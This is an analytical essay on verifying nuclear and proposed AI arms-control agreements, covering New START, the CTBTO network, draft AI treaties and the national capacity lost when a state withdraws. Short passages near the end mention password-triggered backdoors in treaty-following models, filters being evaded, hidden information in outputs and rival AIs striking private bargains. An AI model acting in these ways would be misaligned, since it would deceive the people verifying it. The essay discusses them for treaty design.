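Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had put undeclared warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random picks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%. *Verifying START*, which the Arms Control Association published during negotiations on the first START treaty, argued that this was good enough, because both sides had so many weapons that only large-scale cheating would make a military difference.

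### Counting warheads without inspectors

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it declared the treaty suspended and stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension invalid but began withholding its own data in response.

The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), issued almost five years after the last inspections, expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia had been close to that limit when it last reported, and might have exceeded it by a few warheads for part of the year. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to American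 national security.

The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) predicted that both sides would go on counting missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads over time. This is because a launcher is far easier to see than what it carries. A silo or a submarine is large and takes years to build, but a crew can add a warhead to an existing missile out of sight.

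The State Department conceded that the number would have stayed somewhat uncertain even with inspections. But without a declared figure for each base, U.S. analysts had nothing to compare their own estimates with, and Russia no longer risked an inspector finding a false declaration.

This loss was milder than some had predicted. During an earlier gap, after the first START treaty expired in December 2009, *Close the Verification Gap* (Kimball, 2010) warned that without New START each side would "rapidly lose insight" into the other's forces. The later gap lasted much longer, yet the United States could still rule out a big breach. Kimball's warning was more accurate for warheads. The comparison also slightly overstates what satellites can show on their own, because Russia kept sending data for the first three years after inspections stopped.

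New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Each government now has to judge from its own sources whether the other is respecting them. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

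The two sides also lost the right to an explanation of suspected violations. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators that under a treaty the other side had to respond when the United States demanded one. Satellite images can show something odd at a missile base, but they don't oblige the other side to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* predicts that the result will be more mistrust and worst-case military planning. It proposes "cooperative technical means", in which rivals would make remote monitoring easier for each other instead of hosting inspectors.

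### Why neither side let its services go

No third party judged whether Washington and Moscow were complying with their nuclear treaties. Under New START, the two could only raise complaints with each other in a joint commission. If American analysts had stopped studying Russian missile bases, no one else would have supplied the reports, so a budget official could not have argued that the work was already being done. An official could have argued that about Iraq, where UN inspectors were checking compliance.

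The satellites also served military needs, because images used to count silos for a treaty are also useful for planning a war. The armed forces want these images whether or not a treaty exists, so a government could hardly have saved money on verification without also depriving its military of information.

Part of this protection would carry over to AI. A spy agency that wants to know how strong a rival's AI is will keep looking for the rival's data centres. But fewer military bodies need the ability to inspect training records for treaty violations, so a finance ministry could cut its funding with less resistance.

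Military demand did not protect all verification capacity in the nuclear case either. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that funding cuts at the State Department, the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence have reduced the United States' capacity to carry out a new agreement. These cuts followed years without inspections, and no shared monitor had made the specialists look redundant. A treaty that employs inspectors may therefore preserve some skills that would otherwise disappear.

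Washington and Moscow never relied on a third party to check compliance, so their record also can't show what would have happened if they had. It is evidence that states keep their own means of checking when a treaty gives them no substitute. This weakens the claim that cooperation itself causes national verification capacity to decay, but leaves open whether a good broker would cause it.

### A shared network that returns its raw data

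The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion. It opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory body in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the future organisation, already runs the monitoring. The counts below come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Sensors | What they detect | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
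|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, to refine a location | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismic and sound sensors can locate an explosion. Scientists usually need radioactive particles or gases to show that it was nuclear, and these may not escape from a deep tunnel. Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations that detect such particles and gases.

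The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna almost as they record them. Software there picks out possible events, and analysts check them and produce a reviewed bulletin. The CTBTO then passes both the raw readings and its analysis to any member that has an account. A member normally appoints a national data centre to receive them, often an institute that also does other work. Jamaica's is the earthquake unit at the University of the West Indies.

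Under the treaty's protocol, member states, not the CTBTO, make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. According to the CTBTO's web page *International Data Centre*, states need equal and timely access to all the raw data and results to reach an "informed judgement". The arrangement is also practical, because an accusation of secret testing can start a crisis, and governments are unlikely to leave that decision to technical staff in Vienna. Governments may also hold evidence that the CTBTO's monitoring network lacks. And a secretariat that never finds a state guilty of testing gives its members less reason to attack it.

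### The North Korean test of September 2017

Shock waves from North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, on September 3, 2017, reached stations around the world, and CTBTO members received the readings in near real time. The CTBTO aims to send members an estimated place, time, depth and magnitude within hours of a suspected test.

The analysts' final location used 189 stations. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), they measured a magnitude of 6.07 and narrowed the site to 109 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about six kilometres. Only 22 stations had detected North Korea's first test, in October 2006, at magnitude 4.08, and the area was 880 square kilometres. The network had grown by 2017, but the signal was also about a hundred times stronger.

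A national centre could then check the result for itself. The CTBTO's free software lets it combine the network's data with readings from local stations, so a neighbour of North Korea could check the location against instruments that the CTBTO did not run, and compare the signal with those of the five earlier tests. Other software models how the wind would carry radioactive material, so a centre knows where to look for traces in the following days.

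The CTBTO briefed members on its findings, and analysts recorded more than fifty aftershocks at the site, continuing until late 2023. The event was an easy test of independent judgement, though, because the explosion was very large and North Korea announced it.

### A small tremor near Lop Nur

A much harder case arose in February 2026, when the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes how differently people interpreted the same few seconds of data.

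Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event a magnitude of about 2.75 and thought it looked like an explosion, not an earthquake or mining. CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. CTBTO (2026) later confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, with coordinates about 60 kilometres from each other. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify an explosion, so Floyd said the data could not establish their cause with confidence.

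Norway's seismological institute, NORSAR, independently found a small signal. Its shape was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Outside analysts also studied satellite images of the test site, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reported no sign of a test that day.

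DiNanno claimed that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-tonne explosion would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. That would fall below the network's general detection threshold, but analysts may be able to detect blasts of a few tonnes at known test sites, where they can compare a signal with past explosions.

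Norway's reading was valuable because it came from neither Washington, which had made the accusation, nor the CTBTO, the shared monitor. If the CTBTO had issued only a verdict, other governments would have had to choose between trusting it and trusting Washington. Because they had the readings, they could see how little the seismic evidence established.

But when every state judges for itself, each can judge in its own interest. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing, and Beijing called the accusation a pretext for that decision. Nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspected site, but it is not in force.

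### Who has a working centre

In August 2025 CTBTO counted about 2,000 authorised users in 153 member states and said that some of these states made limited use of their access. The other 34 members, or 18%, had no access to the data. At most 153 members could therefore have had a centre working with the data, and the true number is lower. Members with access but no such centre presumably only read CTBTO's bulletins, but it is hard to tell who does any analysis from the published figures, which count accounts.

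Open data alone evidently doesn't stop states from losing their capacity to check. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a campaign to give every member a working centre, and by the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set one up or re-establish one they had lost. Thirteen had created or reactivated accounts. Some governments had let their access lapse even though the world's best test-monitoring data was free to them, most likely because they had no particular enemy whose tests they feared.

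CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* offers these states equipment and training. In 2025 about 560 people attended its courses and technical meetings, and it installed computer systems in ten countries. Centres also practise in preparedness exercises, where they assess a simulated event and compare results. These exercises matter more here than in most kinds of monitoring because North Korea is the only country known to have conducted a nuclear test this century, so a centre could otherwise go years without a serious case.

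The CTBTO is stricter with its potential inspectors. It keeps a roster of about 240 people trained as stand-in inspectors, since the post of inspector does not legally exist yet. In late 2025 it marked all of them as due for a refresher, and restored them to the roster only after they had passed two timed tests. It also staged full rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and planned a third in Namibia for 2026. Aviation regulators take a similar approach to manual flying, and a state could do the same for analysts who rarely need to contradict an AI broker.

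A centre can be small. The Belgian National Data Centre, founded in 2019, specialises in radioactivity. In 2023 it re-examined 463 measurements that the CTBTO's system had flagged, about nine a week, according to its *Summary of activities in 2023*. It pools expertise on seismic and sound data with Dutch and Luxembourg colleagues under an agreement. Small members of an AI agreement could share an audit team in much the same way.

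Some of the larger centres supply CTBTO with tools. The American centre has given it software for its analysts, the French centre has helped develop its infrasound system, and NORSAR has contributed a way to show the smallest event the network could detect at a given time. Building these tools gives the centres' staff a better understanding of the monitoring system's weaknesses than they would get from its reports alone.

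The strongest members do more than analyse shared data. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

### What each remedy costs and protects

A state can guard against losing its ability to verify compliance by collecting its own evidence, as Washington and Moscow did, or by analysing evidence that a shared monitor has collected.

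| | Own collection | Shared collection, own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, though armed forces already pay for much of it | CTBTO's budget was $139m in 2025, split among members; each also pays for its centre |
| What survives if the state leaves | Its own view from outside | Trained analysts, its own stations and any public data |
| What it loses | Inspections and declared figures | Readings from other countries' stations |
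| Main weakness | Cannot see indoors; few states can afford it | A host country can stop sending data |

The CTBTO's budget works out at about $745,000 per member, though rich countries pay far more and poor ones far less. No small state could put sensors in 89 countries for that amount. Collecting its own data makes sense for a great power that already has satellites in orbit, but nearly every other state's only realistic options are to analyse shared data or not check at all.

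A state's own analysis mainly helps to expose bias, like the small audit team in the lock-in model, and a state that leaves still loses most of the readings its analysts work on. Collecting its own data directly reduces a state's exit cost. When New START's data stopped, for example, American knowledge of Russian forces got worse but did not collapse.

Shared collection depends on the cooperation of the countries being watched. After an accident at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, some Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Russia maintained that sending data from its national stations was "entirely voluntary" (Hiroshima for Peace). The wider network can often make up for missing stations, since many countries can record the ground shaking from a large explosion. An AI broker's evidence would come mostly from inside the rival's own buildings, with no equivalent stations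 in other countries to fall back on.

A state's own means of collecting information also need legal protection. New START's ban on interfering with satellites ended with the treaty. The bans in the ABM Treaty and the 1987 INF Treaty had already ended when the United States withdrew from those treaties in 2002 and 2019, respectively.

### Evidence too secret to share or too large to read

The Lop Nur dispute shows how secrecy limits what a state can do with evidence it collects itself. Yeaw said his judgement rested partly on additional data reviewed since the event (National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*), but he did not publish the data. Eleven days after the accusation, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it. Secret evidence can still guide the government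 that holds it, but it persuades others only if they trust that government, and many have reason not to after the mistaken US claims about Iraqi weapons.

Secrecy is a more basic problem with sharing raw data. Countries can safely exchange seismic readings because these reveal very little about the host except its explosions. The raw records of an AI data centre might reveal the design of its models and the business of its customers. No state would release such records to a rival, and a large part of the reason for having a broker is to avoid doing so.

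Arms inspections have protected the host's secrets by having both sides agree in advance on one fact to reveal. Under New START, the host could cover its warheads, provided inspectors could still count them. An AI equivalent might let each side's experts run a few agreed tests inside a sealed facility and take away only the answers. That would help some national analysts maintain their skills, but they could look only for violations the negotiators had anticipated.

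They might also struggle to agree on what an answer meant. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification works because it uses physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. This seems right for questions about what a model might do, but the lack of an equivalent is less of an obstacle to verifying a limit on computing power, because electricity use and chip numbers are physical quantities too.

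Data volume is the lesser problem for the test ban network, which moves only about 36 gigabytes a day. Its analysts still depend on software to find possible events, and in 2025 the members' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. The program looks for the set of events that best explains the signals arriving at all the stations. Analysts who start from its list may be slower to notice an event it has missed. A national centre that suspects an omission can go back to the raw readings and try another method, and CTBTO also lets members see the program's list before people edit it.

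That safeguard works only if some centres use another method. The CTBTO gives national centres the same program it uses to analyse radioactivity, which saves them money and lets them repeat its work. But a flaw in the program could mislead the CTBTO and every centre that uses it at the same time.

Members of an AI broker would probably need AI of their own to get through its records, preferably built by different people. They could then check by hand a random sample of the cases where the two systems disagreed, plus some where they agreed, in case both had made the same mistake. But they would need the original records for those cases, and if the rival refused to release them, they would have only what they could observe from outside.

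## What proposed AI agreements say about national capacity and withdrawal

The United States and China are far from debating who may read such records. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Government talks on AI had been one of the main results of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing that May. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* noted that Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

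Unlike a shared monitor or an AI broker, an incident channel still leaves each government to notice incidents, decide whether to report them and judge whether the other side's reports are true. Some outside advice also assumed that each country would do its own checking. In July the Carnegie Endowment recommended "AI safety in parallel", meaning limited exchanges about new threats and testing methods that would strengthen each side's own capabilities. The Center for American Progress wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement after the September meeting. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government on July 28 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

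*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, looks more closely at how checking might work. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper discusses how to turn a governance goal into a claim that somebody can check, using approaches based on oversight, proof or infrastructure. It says these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so it is preparation for an agreement and does not set up a broker.

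A first AI agreement might not need a broker. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checking. AI negotiators might similarly limit only what governments can already see, such as large data centres. Each government could then rely mostly on its own services for verification.

### A technical body under two great powers

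The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers were using for leading models in 2025, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

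A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. It would answer to an Executive Council. The United States and China would be the Council's only members at first, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues chose to centralise as little as possible. They thought it would be unprecedented to build a self-sufficient intelligence service inside an international body, so member states would supply most of the intelligence.

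Article X requires the United States and China each to run an independent verification effort based on its existing intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believed that both powers would insist on assurance based on their own analysis. The article also bans members from interfering with one another's satellites or hiding violations from them, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did.

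The draft would give both countries' experts regular practice at verification. A training run between the two thresholds could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. The two governments would also interview researchers and could place auditors inside organisations that might be doing banned work. Inspectors who have to sign an approval have more reason to understand the evidence than analysts who receive a finished report.

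But Article X sets no minimum size for either country's effort. A government could comply with a few officials who filed the technical body's reports, and its finance ministry would have reason to prefer that because it would save money. Inspectors are also not allowed to take data out of a training facility, so the most detailed evidence would stay on the host's premises. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole council, so either power could block an inspection of itself.

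*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would keep far more information within an international agency. The agency would review declared training runs and share nothing about them unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge the case. Members could therefore check an accusation but not a finding of compliance, so they would have little chance of discovering that the agency had missed something.

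### Members other than the United States and China

Under the MIRI draft, members other than the United States and China would have far fewer rights. They could ask for an inspection, raise a concern or suggest an amendment, but the council would decide how to respond. Amendments agreed on by the United States and China would bind every member. Because the council would act by consensus, it could not find that the United States had broken the agreement without American consent.

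The two great powers are also the only states to which the technical body must give all its information. The council may invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive material. In a dispute it must provide "appropriate information", but it has wide discretion over what that includes. Only council members pay for the technical body. This saves smaller states money, but unlike IAEA members, they cannot exert pressure by withholding contributions.

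Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI, and they expect the council to admit other states with significant power. They are probably right that Washington and Beijing would reject any agreement that let a majority overrule them. But the draft therefore protects national verification capacity where it is already strongest. A middle-sized country with a few dozen good analysts would have no right to the data they need, and might well decide not to keep them.

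The companion treaty has nearly the opposite problem, because it would give small states more say over an agency that they would be less able to check. Its council would have 15 seats, ten of them elected, and would decide most questions by majority.

### What a state gives up by leaving

A member could leave the MIRI agreement on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. That wording is standard in arms treaties, and the notice period is longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much less usual term requires the state, during those 12 months, to move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If the state later seemed to be building a banned AI, other countries could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

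The United States and China would therefore lose mainly hardware by leaving. Neither would first have to lose its own ability to monitor the other, so the terms resemble the deposit that the lock-in model suggested as a better deterrent than letting national capacity decay. They also share the deposit's main fault, which is that a state would forfeit its chips even if it left because it had been monitored unfairly. The withdrawal article has no procedure for returning them.

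Probably no one could enforce a penalty on a great power for withdrawing. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to maintain, and they cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The United States would be very unlikely to ship its data centres abroad to comply with a treaty it was leaving. The threat of a penalty would be more credible against a small state, which would already have less say in the agreement.

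Other designs build the penalty for leaving into the equipment. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each great power permanently disable the other's chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move some of their computing to neutral countries in matching steps, so that each had more to lose by leaving. They also consider chips that need a regular licence to keep working. An inspected state that ran the licensing system itself could leave with its chips intact, but the chips might stop working if its rival ran the system.

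Scher and Thiergart examined a much gentler restriction, which would slow the connections between small groups of chips. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, but running a finished model does not, so the restriction could leave ordinary use almost unaffected. A state that left the agreement could resume large training runs by changing its networking equipment. They count this easy exit as an advantage for countries nervous about signing, but also as a weakness, because a new government could easily reverse the policy.

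### Checks that leave no evidence behind

MIRI's draft would put inspectors inside data centres. Harack and colleagues prefer to let each state keep control of its own hardware and data, and they describe how a neutral data centre could check them. If China had to show the United States that a training run had obeyed the rules, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. China's data centre records its computations and issues a stream of short codes calculated from the data. The codes reveal nothing about the data, but they would no longer match if anyone altered it.
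2. China sends the actual data, encrypted, to a data centre in a neutral country whose hardware both sides have examined.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and runs the American tests, without showing either side the other's secrets.
4. Both governments receive the result, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

No existing system does all of this, though Harack and colleagues think current hardware could come close. The scheme gives no central body control over anybody's computers, and several neutral centres could check important cases separately. American experts would have to write good tests, so the United States would also keep that valuable skill.

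The United States would never hold the evidence, however. To repeat a test a year later, it would need China to have kept the data and resend it. The codes would prove that the data was the same, but once the agreement had ended, the United States would have only the codes and no way to see the data they stood for.

Checking a computation by repeating it is also difficult. Harack and colleagues warn that AI calculations may not give exactly the same result twice, and that a cheat could hide information in the last digits of an output, where it would look like noise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also discusses replicability and the storage of sensitive data when considering how to extend checks from training to the large-scale use of finished models.

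Human assessors could examine the cases that software can't settle. In Harack and colleagues' version, they would work inside the neutral centre and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. To keep what they had seen secret, they might then have to accept a ban of several years from working for any government or leading AI company. Under such a ban, the people who know the most about a rival's AI couldn't use that knowledge in the service of their own country.

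### An AI inspector that both sides build

Scher and Thiergart suggest something closer to a true AI broker, an "evaluations bot" that rivals could build jointly. This AI system would run experiments on a secret model and report only a result that was safe to share. In late 2024, they thought such work might be possible in one to four years. But they warned that an AI good enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist attempts to persuade it to break its rules.

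Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler filter that would check everything going into and out of a model and mark it as permitted or not. The country under inspection would run the filter on its own computers but could not see the results, because it might otherwise learn to evade the filter. If the filter wrongly flagged the country's activity, the country would struggle to find out why. They propose sending flagged cases for further inspection, perhaps by a multinational committee in an isolated facility. Only the committee's members could then examine the evidence and decide whether they agreed with the filter's result.

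*Freeing Thucydides* argues that rival AIs could jointly train a successor or inspect each other. With a joint successor, each state would depend on the same system, and a state that had retired its own AI would have to fall back on something older if it left. Mutual inspection would let each side keep its own AI inspector and improve it through use. The inspector would still lose its access when the agreement ended, and both governments would have to watch for a private bargain between the AIs, like the one AI Futures Project imagined.

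### Promises inside each state's own AI

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a commitment with no central monitor. Each government would use AI agents that obeyed its instructions except when doing so would breach a particular treaty. If such agents did much of a government's work, its rivals would have less need to monitor the instructions it gave the agents. The treaty could rely on ordinary legal rules for interpretation or set up a special tribunal for disputes.

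The rival would still need to know that the agents worked that way. Scher and Thiergart, who considered a similar idea, point out that a developer could secretly train a model to ignore its rules when given a certain password. To rule this out, inspectors might have to repeat parts of the training, which requires a great deal of access. They estimate that making such rules dependable would take between one and a hundred years, and they mark the estimate with a question mark.

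A state that left this arrangement would keep its data, analysts and agents. It would have to change the agents so that they stopped treating the old treaty as binding, which might be slow if they ran large parts of the government. The state would be less able to act for a while, but it could still find out as much as before.

The table compares the arrangements. Several of the entries are inferences from how each one would work.

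| Arrangement | Who holds the raw data | Who can reproduce a verdict | What a state has left when it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council: the two powers | The technical body and both powers; training data stay on site | Either power, in most cases | Its own service and the files it has received, but no large chip clusters |
| US–China council: other members | The same bodies | Only members with good sources of their own | Those sources, but no large chip clusters |
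| Central agency | The agency | Members, but only after it finds a violation | Its own sources and files on past violations |
| Neutral data centre | The inspected state | Both sides together, if the data still exist | Tests, results and codes |
| Jointly built AI inspector | The inspected state | Both sides, by running the inspector again | Past results, and perhaps a copy of the inspector |
| Treaty-following agents | Each state | Anyone allowed to examine the agents | Its own service and agents |

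In every row, a departing state loses access to the rival's data centres. It is best off under agreements that gave it records as well as results.

### Could AI rebuild a lost service quickly?

The cases in earlier sections involved people, who can take years to train. An AI analyst would need training only once, and a government could then run as many copies as its computers allowed. If AI analysts were good enough, a state might rebuild the analytical part of its service in months.

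Using AI to rebuild analysis faster would shorten the blind period only partly, because collection would still recover slowly. In the lock-in model's example, eight years of reliance and a five-year rebuild led to 1.8 blind years and an exit cost of 18 units. If half of the missing capacity was analysis, which AI could restore in six months, and the other half was collection, which still took five years, there would be about one blind year and an exit cost of about 10 units. This estimate assumes that each half is useful without the other. If the new analysts had almost nothing to read until collection recovered, the reductions would be much smaller.

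The departing state would also need chips. Under MIRI's terms, it would lose its large clusters but could keep groups of up to 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart give speeds for Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, on 16 chips. It processed about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input a second and generated about 1,000. At that rate, one permitted group could read more than 400 million tokens a day, enough for a great many customs records and news reports. The state would run out of evidence long before it used all of that capacity.

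Copying AI analysts doesn't improve access, since a rival can close its data centres to all of them, and Wasil and colleagues found that observing from outside reveals little about software. AI also can't recover sensor readings from years when nobody recorded them. It could search old commercial images and trade data more thoroughly than people would, which might fill some gaps, but only where somebody had kept the data.

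Other governments' trust would be slow to rebuild too. If a state left a broker and then accused its rival of cheating, it would be asking others to accept the findings of an AI that it had chosen, instructed and run itself. AI has one advantage over human analysts here, because a government could publish the model, its instructions and the evidence, and let others repeat the analysis. That would help with satellite images, but much less with intercepted messages that the government had to keep secret.

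AI's greater benefit may be to make a national service cheaper to keep. In the lock-in model, a patient government gained leverage worth at most 0.9 units a year from a service that cost 2. If AI cut that cost by more than half, the service could be worth keeping for leverage alone, assuming that the broker's operators would exploit any slack. The danger is that ministers would instead close the service, believing AI could restore it whenever they needed it.

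### When national analysts use the broker's model

Cheap AI analysts would be a poor check if they ran on the same model as the broker, because the government would see the two systems agree and feel safer than it should. If the broker and the national system each missed 5% of violations and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1 violation in 400. If the national system missed 60% of the violations the broker missed, both would miss 3 in 100, twelve times as many.

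Using a different company's model might not solve this. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and one model may have been trained on another's output. Even two completely different models can fail together if they receive the same doctored log.

A treaty could make the problem worse. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs would stop governments from training powerful new models for analysis unless the technical body granted an exception. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The broker and all its members might have to choose from those ageing models, and they would probably favour the same few. Exceptions for models used in verification would widen the choice, but each one could also be used to hide a banned project.

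Governments can measure how much two systems have in common by giving both the same test cases with known answers. For example, if each system missed 20 of 200 cases, they would share about two misses on average by chance. Twelve shared misses would point to a shared weakness. Governments should also have people study some of the cases without either system, because the score would not reveal a weakness that the test's designers shared with the models.

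### Safeguards and signs that they are failing

Any agreement could include provisions to protect national capacity. The costs below are rough, and negotiators would need to adjust the suggested thresholds.

| Safeguard | Cost | Main weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum national staff and budget | About $12m a year in pay for a team of 30 | Staff may just pass on the broker's reports | The team writes fewer than half of its judgements before seeing the broker's |
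| Rights to raw data | Storage, computing and some loss of secrecy | The inspected state can refuse | The team can't reproduce one in ten of the verdicts it samples |
| A yearly drill without the broker | One month of staff time | A ministry can make the test easy | The team finds a falling share of planted violations |
| Copies of records held by each party | Storage and tight security | Sealed copies are useless without the rival's keys | Records in a random sample won't open or don't match their codes |
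| Notice period with continued service | Almost nothing until someone leaves | The rival can shut the broker out early | Estimated rebuild time is longer than the notice period |

The staffing figure assumes ten engineers at $1m a year and twenty analysts at $100,000, in line with the pay that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported. A great power could easily afford this, and smaller allies could share a team. A fixed number of posts would soon look outdated if AI took over much of the work, so a treaty might do better to require a set number of independent judgements each year. Someone would have to record when the team wrote each judgement, because an analyst who had already read the broker's verdict could be influenced by it.

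Rights to raw data are the hardest provision to negotiate. MIRI's draft gives these rights to two governments, and extending them to every member would spread secrets among dozens of intelligence services. One compromise would let each member's experts examine a random sample of original records inside a secure building. They would learn less than from full copies, but they could test whether the broker's conclusions followed from the evidence. Members would also have to use this right, and some members of the nuclear test ban's monitoring body have let their access to free data lapse.

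Drills need a fair number of test cases. If a team found 14 of 20 planted violations one year and 8 of 20 the next, the drop could be due to chance. A fall from 35 to 20 out of 50 would be much harder to explain that way. An outside body should write the cases, because a ministry that wants to cut the service could choose very easy ones, and the service might do the same to protect its reputation.

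Copies of ordinary records would be easy to keep and useful. Under MIRI's draft, each member would update its chip register at least every 90 days, so a state that kept the registers for eight years would have more than 30 snapshots of its rival's declared hardware. After leaving the agreement, it could compare these with later satellite images and customs data. A third country could store the secret records under a lock that needed both sides' keys, but the inspected state could refuse to use its key once relations had broken down. Dividing the key among several neutral parties would reduce that risk, though it would give more people a chance to leak the contents.

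Notice periods are short compared with rebuild time. In the example with a five-year rebuild, 12 months of continued service would cut the exit cost from 18 units to about 11.5. Halving it would take almost 18 months, still far less time than Britain had when it left Euratom. MIRI's draft does not state that a departing power would keep receiving information during its 12 months' notice, but the power would still be a member, so the duty to share everything presumably continues. A treaty should state this explicitly and apply it to members in a dispute as well, because a rival could otherwise stop the data by calling the other side's complaint a breach.

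Governments would have a strong reason to hide the results of these tests. If a state published a score showing that it could no longer find planted violations, its rival would learn how little the state could detect and that its threat to leave was no longer credible. But if only the ministry saw the score, it could cut the service further without anyone objecting. A legislature's intelligence committee or a national audit office could receive the scores in confidence and have the power to block further cuts until the scores improved.
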